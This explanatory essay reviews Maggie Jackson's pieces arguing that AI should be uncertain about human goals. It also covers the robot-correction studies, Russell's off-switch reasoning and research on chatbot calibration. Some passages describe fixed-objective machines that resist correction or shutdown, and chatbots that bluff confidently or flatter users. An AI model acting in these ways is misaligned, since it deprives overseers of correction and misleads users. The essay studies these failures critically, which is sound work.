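# Maggie Jackson's essays on why AI should be uncertain about human goals

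## The essays, where they appeared and how they were received

Maggie Jackson, an American journalist, argued in a book and several essays published in 2023 and 2024 that AI systems should be unsure of what people want from them, and should show it. She wrote that such systems accept correction, are better partners for the people who work with them, and will probably let someone switch them off.

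The designers of a navigation app have to tell it what a good route is, and the obvious measure is minutes to arrival, the fewer the better. Keeping that number low is the app's *objective*, the goal that a machine's makers build or train it to achieve. Engineers often write an objective as a score for the machine to maximise, and here the score goes up as the minutes go down. If a driver with a carsick child in the back seat turns off the twisting mountain road that the app picked, the app recalculates and directs the driver back to it, since that is still the fastest way. The driver can turn off five times and get the same response each time. The app has a *fixed objective*, one that it treats as complete, correct and closed to revision, so it registers the driver's turns only as departures from the route.

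*Alignment* means getting an AI system to do what people want and value. The app is badly aligned with this driver, even though it works exactly as designed. Jackson's remedy, from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, would be an app that starts with several guesses about what the driver cares about (speed, comfort, avoiding tolls) and treats a turn off the mountain road as evidence for one of them.

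### Jackson and the book

Jackson is a reporter who came to AI late. Sounds True's *Maggie Jackson*, a biography on the audio publisher's website, mentions a column at the *Boston Globe* and work as a foreign correspondent for the Associated Press in Asia and Europe. Jackson said on the Templeton Ideas Podcast that she had written about technology since the mid-1990s, with growing alarm. Her earlier book *Distracted* was about how a life full of devices and interruptions affects attention. The publicity for a later podcast, Skeptic's *Maggie Jackson — Uncertain*, credits *Distracted* with helping to inspire a digital well-being programme that Google started in 2018. Jackson told Sounds True that the new book completes a trilogy that began with a book on the nature of home in the digital age, and that the new book changed her far more than the other two.

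Prometheus Books published *Uncertain: The Wisdom and Wonder of Being Unsure* on 7 November 2023. Jackson had originally set out to study the kinds of thinking needed in a hurried age, with uncertainty as the subject of the first chapter. She assumed that being unsure was something to get rid of quickly on the way to an answer, but her research changed her mind, as she explains in *My 3 Greatest Revelations* (Jackson, 2023). She writes about what philosophers call epistemic uncertainty, a person's recognition that they have reached the limits of their knowledge, as opposed to randomness in the world.

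Most of the book is about people. Jackson watches a Toronto surgeon nearly make a fatal error, goes canvassing with activists in Los Angeles, and reconstructs how the NASA team behind the Mars rovers used disagreement. The last chapter is about AI. She told the Templeton podcast that the idea of an "I don't know robot" had made her more hopeful about technology than anything she had come across in a long time.

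### The pieces in order of date

*The Virtues of Not Knowing*, the first extract from Jackson's book, ran in the science magazine Nautilus on 20 November 2023. It presents tolerance of uncertainty as a human virtue and does not discuss machines, though Jackson later argues that machines should have the same quality. It opens with an experiment that the psychologist Else Frenkel-Brunswik carried out at Berkeley after the Second World War. Participants looked at a series of drawings in which a cat gradually turned into a dog, and some of them clung to their first answer almost to the end. Jackson then describes a 2016 study in which strangers with opposing politics argued online about subjects such as abortion and gun control. The researchers had told half the pairs to score points and the other half to learn from each other. After fifteen minutes, the learners were more willing to revise their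 positions and no less confident in them.

The first of the essays to discuss AI was *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, also published in Nautilus, on 5 December 2023. It was new writing, Jackson's account of working on the book. Its third part, about a third of the text, is on AI and is headed "Uncertainty May Save Humanity". Jackson concedes there that "the jury is out" on whether people overstate the risks of AI, then reports that dozens of leading laboratories are redesigning their systems to be unsure of their aims. She also says, without naming a study, that people who work with uncertain robots do better at shared tasks.

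Jackson summarized the book in five points for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, and read them aloud for its app. The summary, *The Surprising Secret to Enhanced Performance and Groundbreaking Ideas*, is undated but presents the book as new. The fifth point, under nearly the same heading as in Nautilus, covers AI and includes some closing thoughts on how people might treat one another. In only a few sentences, Jackson argues that it is risky to give powerful systems a mission and leave them to it, and that AI that can be unsure of its aims will be "more honest, teachable, inclusive, and safe". She doesn't explain what the argument is based on.

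"AI and Uncertainty", which Jackson adapted from her book, is her only full statement of the argument outside it. Skeptic published it online on 3 May 2024 and in print in issue 29.1. It is more than two thousand words long, all on AI, and is the only one of these pieces to introduce the scientists behind the idea at any length: Russell, the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan, and Dylan Losey, whose laboratory at Virginia Tech builds robots that signal their own uncertainty. Jackson also words the claim about switching off carefully here, writing that a machine uncertain about human goals "likely will be open to being shut down" and attributing this to preliminary studies. In the shorter pieces, she writes of unstoppable machines and of saving humanity, and doesn't mention the studies.

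The essay is dated May 2024, but Jackson interviewed Russell in the autumn of 2022 and Dragan a few weeks later, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time it was published, most readers took AI to mean chatbots, which the essay does not mention. Its examples are mostly robot arms, along with a model that searches for new antibiotics.

Jackson did place an opinion piece in the *New York Times* that winter, "How to Thrive in an Uncertain World", and its subject was mental health. Bownds (2024), in *Tolerance of uncertainly as a key to resilience*, quotes from it at length: researchers at Ohio State, for example, found more stress and anxiety during the pandemic among adults who tolerated uncertainty badly. The AI argument itself ran in magazines and in pieces that promoted the book. (Jackson returned to AI in two essays for expert surveys, Jackson (2025) and Jackson (2026), but those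 are about what the technology does to people.)

### Reviews, prizes and readers

Reviewers mostly liked *Uncertain* and read it as popular psychology. An anonymous reviewer in *Library Journal* praises Jackson as a storyteller and recommends the book to people with a general interest in "psychology, sociology, management, or the philosophy of science", but does not mention AI. Pagliarella (2024), in a warm review in the *Presbyterian Outlook*, recommends it to church leaders as a cure for defensiveness.

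The most searching review came from the broadcaster Timandra Harkness, in the online magazine UnHerd. Harkness (2024) calls Jackson's contention refreshing but warns that tolerance can slide into relativism. Someone who treats every value as open to doubt has no basis for saying that the Taliban are wrong to keep girls out of school. For Harkness, the harder question is therefore what people should be certain about. Harkness does not apply this argument to machines, but it applies to them too. A system that is uncertain about what people want must at least be certain that what people want is what counts, and somebody has to build that certainty in.

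The book has received many honours of varying weight. *Library Journal* named it one of the ten best social-science titles of 2023, according to Mars Hill Audio's *Maggie M. Jackson*. The distributor's page, Simon & Schuster's *Uncertain*, lists it among the Next Big Idea Club's top 25 non-fiction books of 2024. In *Uncertainty*, while introducing an interview about museums, the podcaster Claire Bown reports that it won a regional prize, Nonfiction Book of the Year from the Independent Publishers of New England. Sounds True adds that *Greater Good* magazine chose it as one of the best books of the year. Several biographies also say that it was "nominated for a National Book Award", but publishers enter books for that award themselves, so the phrase may mean only that Prometheus submitted it.

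One prize came from an AI organization, the Artificiality Institute, which is interested in how people think and live alongside the technology. It gave *Uncertain* one of its book awards in 2024 and interviewed Jackson in March 2025. The description of the episode, Artificiality's *Maggie Jackson* (2025), focuses on how people can remain critical thinkers when algorithms give them confident answers, rather than on whether an algorithm should have doubts about its goal.

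Ordinary readers were less enthusiastic about *Uncertain* than the prize juries. On Goodreads, its 204 ratings average about 3.6 stars out of five. A software developer there counts it among his favourite books. Others complain of padding, and one wonders why it matters that Jackson waited two hours to see the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. The Skeptic essay has some similar incidental detail, such as the description of Russell as "a thin, dapper man" and the red T-shirt worn by the student who corrects the robot. Early readers on NetGalley, a site that hands out advance copies, were split in much the same way, though two of the reviews there also appear on Goodreads.

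### Responses to the argument about AI

AI often received little attention in Jackson's interviews from the period. Vox's *How to live in uncertain times* (2024), a conversation with the host Sean Illing first released that January, is about why people hate uncertainty and what they can gain from it. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic*, interviewed Jackson for an episode released on 2 April 2024, a month before the magazine put the essay online. The episode's introduction, which is the publisher's blurb, mentions AI in only half a sentence. The public-radio programme To the Best of Our Knowledge, however, lists AI with psychology and surgery among the fields where a science of uncertainty is emerging.

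Jackson discussed the idea briefly on the Templeton Ideas Podcast, in an episode of 20 November 2023. The host told her that he had never seen uncertainty and AI paired before, and asked how uncertainty could be useful to AI. Jackson answered that since the 1950s AI had rested on a single definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals, and that machines built on this definition pursue a goal however they can. She asked listeners to picture a household robot that stops to ask how they would like their coffee. The host did not question any of this and went on to ask what kind of surgeon she would choose for a difficult operation.

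The Skeptic essay drew no reader comments on its page, so the closest thing to a public response is Goodreads reviewers' comments on the final chapter of Jackson's book. At least four of the reviewers stopped reading before that chapter. Only nine of the thirty or so reviews on the first page mention AI, usually in one sentence. Aaron Mikulsky, who liked the book and copied out pages of quotations, thought the AI section "very weak" and would have cut it. Another reader wrote that the last two chapters, on children who grow up in chaos and on uncertain AI, made a slow book worthwhile. Rob Brock, who read it for a book club at work, called the chapter a great discussion that seemed slightly disconnected from the rest.

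Some readers enjoyed it for what it told them about people. One was fascinated by how much we learn about ourselves in trying to create intelligence, and Beth Bonness liked the idea that uncertain AI might make humans better too. Readers rarely discuss whether the machines would behave as Jackson describes, though one reviewer, who found the book bland, repeats as settled fact her claim that AI "does better" when it has learned to allow for uncertainty.

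## Jackson's case for machines that are unsure what people want

Jackson's argument begins with a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, which she gave on the Templeton podcast. She writes in Nautilus that an AI system's goal might be to stack a package or find a tumour.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the definition to Aristotle, who said that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. Later thinkers made it mathematical. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed choosing the action with the best average outcome, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a full theory of rational choice on such ideas. Computer scientists who needed a working definition of intelligence in the 1940s and 1950s could adopt this existing one. Some tried to imitate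 human thinking instead, but that approach lost out.

Russell accepts the definition as a description of people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives. He rejects it for machines because they have no such entitlement and their makers can rarely write down completely what they want from them. In the interview *Will AI rule the world?*, he gave the journalist Harry de Quetteville a replacement definition, under which a machine is beneficial if its actions are likely to serve *our* objectives rather than its own.

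### Doubt about the world, certainty about the goal

In the 1980s, AI researchers gave up the assumption that a machine could know the exact state of the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned to Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a belief as evidence comes in. A program could now put the chance that a pedestrian would step off the kerb at 20 percent, raise the figure when the pedestrian leaned forward, and plan for either outcome. Jackson, in Skeptic's *AI and Uncertainty*, credits Pearl with giving AI "wiggle room", but adds that the machine's goal stayed fixed.

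Russell finds the omission puzzling. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that researchers in that decade were already working on programs to recommend medical treatments, and that no program could know at the start what a given patient, the family, the doctors and the insurer each wanted.

In the example of the navigation app and its carsick passenger, doubt about the goal would change which route the app chooses. Suppose the app assigns a 70 percent chance that the driver wants speed and a 30 percent chance that the driver wants comfort. It scores the mountain road 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, and a gentler valley road 6 for speed and 8 for comfort. On average the mountain road scores 7 and the valley road 6.6, so the app starts with the mountain road. Then the driver turns off. If drivers who want comfort do that nine times in ten, and drivers who want speed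 do it one time in ten, Bayes' theorem cuts the probability of speed from 70 percent to about 21 percent. The mountain road now scores about 2 and the valley road about 7.6, so the app switches to the valley road. An app that began at 100 percent for speed would still be at 100 percent after the fifth turn, because no evidence can shift a probability of 100 percent.

For uncertainty to change a machine's behavior, the machine must also treat people's actions as evidence about what they want. Russell points out that a machine with no prospect of further evidence can average its possible objectives into one, and will then behave exactly like a machine with a fixed objective. The app, for example, would stay on the mountain road, which scores 7 against 6.6 for the alternative.

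### The arm and the mug

Dragan showed Jackson two videos of this difference. In the first, a robot arm in her laboratory carries a coffee mug several feet above a table, and a graduate student named Ellis pushes the arm down. In the experiment's scenario, the mug is his favourite and would break if it fell from that height. The arm gives way while he pushes, then springs back to its old path as soon as he lets go. In the second video, Ellis pushes once and steps back, and the arm carries the mug a few inches above the table.

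The springy arm treats Ellis's push as a disturbance. The other arm uses it as the navigation app used the driver's turn. Jackson adds that a machine can learn its goal from people and still end up like the springy arm. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Russell has worked on since 1998, a machine watches people do a task and works out what objective would explain their behaviour. A robot trained that way may take correction during training but then, once in use, pursue the objective it inferred as rigidly as if an engineer had typed it in.

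Jackson extends the argument to the off switch. An attempt to turn the robot off is also information about what people want, so a robot that is unsure what they want will probably allow it.

The videos make the idea very clear, but they are a laboratory's demonstration of its own work, and Jackson herself says that the robot's inner workings are not visible. A robot can interpret a push as information about height only if someone has already included height among the things the robot considers a person might care about.

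### Where Russell got the idea

The Skeptic essay opens with Russell on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal. It struck him that AI's purpose was to improve the overall quality of human experience and, in Jackson's telling, that AI would have to be uncertain to keep learning what people want.

The story had already appeared in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), which has the same quotation from Russell about the music but dates his idea of making machines uncertain to a few months later. In that version, Russell was discussing inverse reinforcement learning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting at the German foreign ministry when he saw that a machine unsure of people's preferences could use the technique to learn more about them. Russell's account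 to de Quetteville falls between the two versions. He noticed on the train that AI doesn't know what the quality of human experience is, then tucked the thought away.

Russell set out the result in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as three principles. The first is that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, which provides the built-in certainty that even an uncertain machine needs. The second is that the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests and even inaction.

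The second principle covers only a machine's initial uncertainty, but Russell told Jackson that a key part of his Paris epiphany was realising that the uncertainty is permanent. *If We Succeed* offers some reasons to agree. Behaviour is a poor guide to preferences. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so the machine has to work out whether it is serving a person's preferences in 2022 or in 2035.

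Russell lists both as open research problems. He also asks how to weigh one person's wishes against another's and how to keep a machine from nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Jackson mentions that human goals are complex and shifting but doesn't treat that as a difficulty for the approach.

### Machines that show their doubt

Ellis can tell that the second robot has changed course, but not what else it is unsure of. Jackson therefore wants machines to be unsure and to show it. She went to Losey's laboratory at Virginia Tech to try such a machine, which she calls an "I-Don't-Know" robot.

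The robot was a five-foot arm, and she guided it by hand to draw a line down a table. It had three sets of inflatable armbands, at the base, in the middle and near the end. When it was unsure about one aspect of the job, such as the angle of its claw, the corresponding band in each set inflated, so wherever she held the arm she could, as Losey told her, "actually touch the robot's uncertainty."

*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) describes the bands as plastic pouches whose air pressure rises with the robot's uncertainty, from 1 pound per square inch at 0 percent to 3 at 100 percent. For one experiment, the researchers trained an arm on expert demonstrations of household tasks but left out either the beginning or the end of each task. When a person guided the arm through the whole task, the pouches swelled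 during the part missing from its training. The person could then teach only that part again.

In Skeptic, Losey admits that with standard robots even he has to "press play" and hope. Jackson argues that the problem is worse for people outside the laboratory, because AI systems help decide who gets parole, a job interview or a loan, and often nobody can say why. Publishing a system's objective or training data would not be enough, since people also need to know what the system is uncertain about.

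Too much information can also be useless. Another of Losey's robots demonstrated for Jackson the many ways it might stack dishes, some so alike that she couldn't tell them apart. How much doubt a machine should show, and what kind, is still an open question. Jackson's claim that people work better with uncertain robots depends on a few user studies.

### The police robot

The moral part of the argument comes from the British computer scientist Julian Hough. In *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, Hough and Schlangen (2017) had argued that a robot's movements should show people how sure it is, as well as what it intends. Hough gave Jackson the hypothetical example of a police robot that is 60 percent confident it has found a suspect, and whose designers have set it to act on anything above 50 percent. If the robot doesn't show its doubt, he says, the result could be fatal.

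Jackson uses the police robot in all three pieces, with different details. In Nautilus, the robot reports that the man running down the street is only 70 percent likely to be the suspect, whereas a more confident machine would tell its human partner to shoot. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, the robot gives the same estimate as a 30 percent chance that the man is not the suspect, instead of approving an arrest. Only the Skeptic version names Hough or gives a threshold.

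The threshold matters more than the percentages. Suppose the robot has good *calibration*, so its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it acts whenever it is 60 percent sure, it will go after the wrong person four times in ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake is. If acting against an innocent man is *k* times as bad as letting the suspect go, the robot should act only when its confidence is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The threshold should be 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90 percent if the first is nine times as bad. Whoever chose 50 percent made that judgement for everyone else. An officer who hears only that the robot has found the suspect knows nothing of the judgement or the uncertainty. This fits Hough's complaint that designers hide uncertainty without getting rid of it.

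### Many candidate antibiotics

Jackson's last example comes from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec where Yoshua Bengio and others developed Generative Flow Networks, or GFlowNets. She says they search for many possible answers where other models produce one, and that they show promise in finding peptides (small proteins) that might become antibiotics.

*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. The network builds a peptide one amino acid at a time, and learns to produce each possible peptide with a probability proportional to its score, for example its predicted power to kill bacteria. If the only possible peptides scored 9, 8 and 3, the network would produce them 45, 40 and 15 percent of the time, whereas a program built to maximise the score would always produce the one that scored 9.

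Variety is valuable because early tests are unreliable. A typical search might screen a million candidates by computer, test a thousand on bacteria in the laboratory and ten in small mammals such as mice, and take one into human trials. Similar candidates tend to fail together, so near-copies of the top scorer could all fail at the same stage. The researchers also use a second model, which predicts each peptide's score and estimates how far off the prediction might be. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023), a later overview, describes how those estimates steer the search towards promising, little-explored regions. Jain and colleagues obtained batches that were more varied and more novel than those from existing methods and still scored well.

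### Two kinds of doubt

Jackson presents these machines as examples of one idea, but they are not all unsure about the same sort of thing.

| Example | What the machine is unsure about | Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm carrying the mug | Whether Ellis minds the height | About goals | A push |
| "I-Don't-Know" arm | How its teacher wants part of a task done | Mostly about goals | Another demonstration |
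| Police robot | Whether the man is the suspect | About facts | Better evidence of who he is |
| GFlowNets | Which peptides will work | About facts | Laboratory tests |

The mug robot could locate the mug to the millimetre without having learned that Ellis wants it lower. The police robot has no uncertainty about whether it should catch the suspect, and the peptide search has none about whether it should find peptides that kill bacteria. Jain and colleagues concede that the ideal usefulness of a drug candidate can be hard to define, and a varied list of candidates gives some protection against a badly chosen score. But the network learns from test results which peptides score well, and it gets no information from the chemists about whether the score reflects what they really want.

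Support for making machines unsure about facts is therefore not support for making them unsure about what people want. A police robot could accurately report its 60 percent estimate and still ignore an officer who told it to stop, because it is unsure about the man but not about whether to pursue him. The mug robot accepts correction without ever stating a probability. In Jackson's own history, machines after Pearl could reason about uncertain facts and still treat people as obstacles. Similarly, if GFlowNets turn up a new antibiotic, that will be good news about drug discovery but not evidence that a household robot will let its owner correct it.

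The two kinds of doubt can lead to opposite designs. Russell wants machines that act for people while unsure what those people want. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead propose a "Scientist AI" that would be explicitly uncertain about facts and have no goals to pursue. It would explain and predict rather than act. It could also vet other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if the risk was higher than people were willing to accept.

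### What Jackson adds

Jackson did none of the engineering and doesn't suggest that she did. As a reporter, she brought together researchers who work on different problems, tried a robot herself, and got Russell to say plainly that a machine should always be uncertain about what people want.

Jackson also describes the same fault in people. In the Next Big Idea Club summary, she contrasts "routine" experts, who cling to what they know when something goes wrong, with "adaptive" experts, who stop to test more possibilities. A robot with a fixed objective resembles an extreme case of the routine expert, but the comparison is limited. Jackson explains that in people, not knowing triggers a stress response that broadens attention and improves working memory. A robot arm has no such response, so uncertainty helps it only by letting it use evidence.

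Jackson also hopes that people will learn humility from humble machines. Some of the scientists told her that building such systems was inspiring them to be more humble and honest, and Dragan said that uncertainty "teaches you a little bit of what to aspire to". Russell had expressed a similar hope to Quanta Magazine, suggesting that the approach might be useful in bringing up children. The evidence is thin, because it consists of a few remarks by people who study uncertainty professionally, and Jackson offers the idea only as something that may happen someday.

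### From robots to chatbots

In her two essays for Elon University's expert surveys, written in January 2025 and January 2026, Jackson turned from robots to search engines and chatbots.

Jackson (2025) worries about instant answers. People already tended to take the first result from a search engine, and now that Google puts an AI-written summary at the top of its results, fewer click through to the sources. She expects this to worsen *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. She again criticizes the old definition of intelligence, this time for its effect on people, who learn from goal-driven machines to value speed and results over slower kinds of thinking. She still mentions Russell and hopes for AI that is unsure of its aims and so more "transparent, honest and interruptible".

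A year later, Jackson (2026) calls human complacency the biggest danger of the coming years. She cites research from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that found some popular chatbots 50 percent more sycophantic than people. She reports that people who consult flattering chatbots about a quarrel become surer that they are right and less willing to make up, and that they trust these chatbots more than neutral ones. Jackson doesn't make the connection, but this complicates Russell's third principle, because a machine that learned what people want from their behaviour might well infer that they want flattery.

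In 2026 Jackson still dislikes quick, effortless certainty, as she did in 2023, but her remedy has changed. She now recommends friction, such as a meditation app that makes new users sit through a tutorial, or universities that go back to oral and handwritten exams. She does not mention Russell or machines that are unsure of their aims, and calls instead for users to be unsure themselves.

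## Do people work better with machines that show doubt?

Jackson writes in Skeptic that people who worked with uncertain robots in early user studies did better at their tasks, with less time and effort. She names none of the studies, but she quotes a participant who said the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) reports the same remark from an experiment Dragan helped run at Berkeley, and uses the same story of a mug carried too high.

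### How a push changes the objective

The robot in the experiment scores each possible path by weighting and adding up features of the motion, such as its speed and the cup's height above the table. It has a list of features that might matter, but not the weights that reflect how much the person cares about each one.

When someone pushes the arm, the program first guesses what path the person would have liked, by spreading the push into a smooth bend in the path it had planned. It then compares the two paths and adjusts each weight:

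new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

Suppose the planned path runs through ten points, each 60 centimetres above the table, so the heights add up to 6 metres. The weight on height is 0, so height doesn't affect which path the robot chooses for carrying the mug. Ellis pushes the arm down, and the heights on the bent path add up to 4 metres. If α is 0.5, the new weight is 0 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1. The robot now loses a point for each metre of height, so it plans a lower path. If Ellis then leaves the arm alone, the weight stays at −1 because there is no new bend to learn from. If α were 0, the weight would have stayed at 0 and the arm would have sprung back.

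In the mathematics behind the rule, α is the variance of the robot's initial beliefs about the weights, so it measures how unsure the robot is at the start. A robot that was certain of its objective would have an α of 0 and learn nothing, which supports Jackson. But in the full version of the theory, the robot would consider every possible set of weights and sometimes act just to learn more. Bajcsy and colleagues could not compute that fast enough for a moving arm, so their robot follows its single best guess and never acts to gather information.

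### Ten people and a cup

The researchers recruited ten people at Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. In each of three tasks, the robot started with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high, or carried it over a laptop. Participants had to correct the robot by hand with as little effort as possible. They did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a springy one like the arm in Dragan's first video. People might have disagreed about the best path, so the researchers chose one and showed it to the participants beforehand.

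With the learning robot, participants pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the one they had seen. They also liked it much better. On a seven-point scale, they rated it an average of 5.1 for understanding the task, against 1.7 for the springy robot, and 4.8 for collaboration, against 1.8. But they didn't find it easier to anticipate, rating it 4.7 against 4.9 for the springy robot, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant said that if you pushed the learning robot hard enough, it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

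Only ten people took part, but each of them used both robots and the differences were large, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The choice of comparison is a bigger limitation. Both robots started out wrong and only one could learn, so that one was bound to do better if the learning worked at all. The result is good evidence that people do better with a robot they can correct, but it is no evidence about robots that show doubt, because neither robot showed any. The predictability scores do suggest that people would have benefited from some sign of what the robot was learning.

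Correction has its own problems because people push clumsily. Someone who presses a mug down may also tip it, and a robot that treats the whole push as deliberate will learn that its owner likes a tilted mug. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. To address it, they change only the one weight that best explains the push. In a further user study, they compared this rule with the one that treats the whole push as deliberate.

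### Armbands against a screen

The inflating armbands that Jackson tried display a robot's doubt. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues tested them in two teaching experiments. In the first, ten people at Virginia Tech taught a robot arm the parts of household tasks that were missing from its training. They used three displays in turn, which were a percentage on a computer screen, an inflatable bag lying on the table, and the same kind of bag wrapped around the robot arm.

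With the wrapped bag, people spent the least time teaching and the robot's uncertainty fell the most. They also said the bag distracted them less. But they were not significantly better at finding the part that needed teaching than people who read the percentage off the screen. All three displays gave the same information, so the experiment could show that touch is a good way to convey a robot's doubt, but not that conveying the doubt is better than leaving it out.

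The second experiment came closer to testing that. Twelve people guided a different arm through a mock welding job while the robot signalled whether they should attend to its height, its angle or its distance from the table's edge. Everyone did the job once with no signals, then repeated it with a screen and with two arrangements of armbands. When every set of bands carried all three signals, as on the arm that Jackson guided, people finished faster than with the screen, but their demonstrations were no more accurate. When each signal had its own place along the arm, the demonstrations were worse, because people had to keep moving their hands to feel for the next one. Eight participants preferred the first arrangement, four preferred the screen and none preferred the second.

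The run without signals always came first, so practice could explain any later improvement. The researchers had also scheduled the signals at random, so the signals effectively worked as instructions about what to do next. A proper test of Jackson's claim would use one learning robot, with its display of doubt on for some runs and off for others, in random order.

Jackson calls the studies "initial" in Skeptic, but her shorter version of the claim in Nautilus drops even that qualification. The experiments involved 32 participants, nearly all of them young and from two universities, in sessions with a robot set up to need their help. They don't show whether a warehouse worker would do better over a month with a robot that kept signalling its doubts.

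### The robot with a moral dilemma

Jackson also describes an experiment in which a robot in the room with participants voiced uncertainty about a moral dilemma, and they judged it more intelligent than one that claimed to be sure. She names no source for this in the essay. Even if the finding is solid, it concerns how intelligent the robot seemed, not whether it helped people decide well.

Another experiment, by contrast, found that a robot's hesitation made little difference to how people rated it. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video of a robotic head discussing whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. In one version the robot said it would push him. In the other it looked around a lot, said "hm" and answered that it would "probably" push him. On a five-point scale,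 viewers rated the confident robot's competence at 2.81 and the hesitant one's at 2.80. Their ratings of its warmth and morality hardly differed either.

The 53 viewers who had never heard of the trolley problem blamed the hesitant robot more than the confident one, with median ratings of 5 and 3.5. Most viewers thought that pushing the man was wrong, and they may have blamed the hesitant robot more because it seemed to have thought about it first. In a journal article on two experiments, Stellmach and Lindner (2019) again found that people new to the dilemma blamed the hesitant robot more. The second experiment suggested that they did so because the robot seemed more human.

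People can at least recognise a robot's doubt. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), people who watched videos of a robot arm could usually tell whether its movements were meant to express confidence, curiosity, hesitance, fear or inactivity. But the signal can be weak. For *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), a study of social robots and high-school students, researchers made a robot pause, tilt its head and purse its lips to show doubt. The 59 people who checked the videos rated it 2.86 on average, on a scale from 1 (highly uncertain) to 7 (highly certain), so it seemed only slightly unsure. The version meant to be neutral scored 4.45, which is slightly confident.

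### Why chatbots guess

A chatbot can express doubt in words. As with the police robot, this helps users only if the doubt is well calibrated. The chatbot's confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A chatbot that got 63 percent of trivia questions right and claimed 63 percent confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its users wouldn't know which answers to check.

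Language models have some of this ability internally. They assign probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can ask a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of each option. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that these probabilities were well calibrated for the largest models when the questions were suitably formatted.

Users normally see only the words, which can be far more confident. The mathematician Terence Tao complained about this in "The Edge of Mathematics", an interview with Matteo Wong that The Atlantic published on 24 February 2026 and the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. Tao said that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately" and usually either give no useful indication of it or present their answers as certain. He doesn't object to tentative suggestions if they are labelled as tentative. He would also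 like AI companies to build tools for working through hard problems in conversation, instead of tools that work alone and return an answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations on how developers train and test language models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. A birthday that appears only once in the training text is also hard to learn. The researchers' theory predicts that if 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model just trained on it will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

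Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent sure of an answer averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so guessing always scores better on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

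They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, by answering, so it would do better to abstain. The police robot's threshold rests on the same arithmetic, but here whoever sets the test has to state openly how bad a mistake is.

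Guessing certainly earns chatbots higher scores under the usual marking. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why they bluff, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest that chatbots may also bluff because developers train them on the preferences of human raters, who like long and detailed explanations. Another possibility is that once a model has given an answer, it goes on to write whatever best fits that answer.

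### What people do with a chatbot's doubt

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge whether a model's answers were right. Participants read its answers to difficult exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers then measured how often a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by guessing. The models' internal probabilities gave 75 to 78 percent, while the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations gave only about 60 percent.

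In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with a statement that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's confidence in the answers fell as the wording became more doubtful. People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were clearly better at judging which answers to trust.

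The participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, however. They agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, which was mostly sensible even though it looks like automation bias. When they overruled the model, they were right only 33 percent of the time, while the model would have been right on 39 percent of the same questions. An honest warning signaled that an answer was shaky but didn't provide a better one. A person at home could respond to the same warning by looking the answer up or asking someone who knows, but the experiment didn't allow either.

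The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, and newer chatbots may phrase uncertainty better or worse. The lesson about users will probably last longer, because it depends on what users know and what else they can consult.

### When doubt is worth showing

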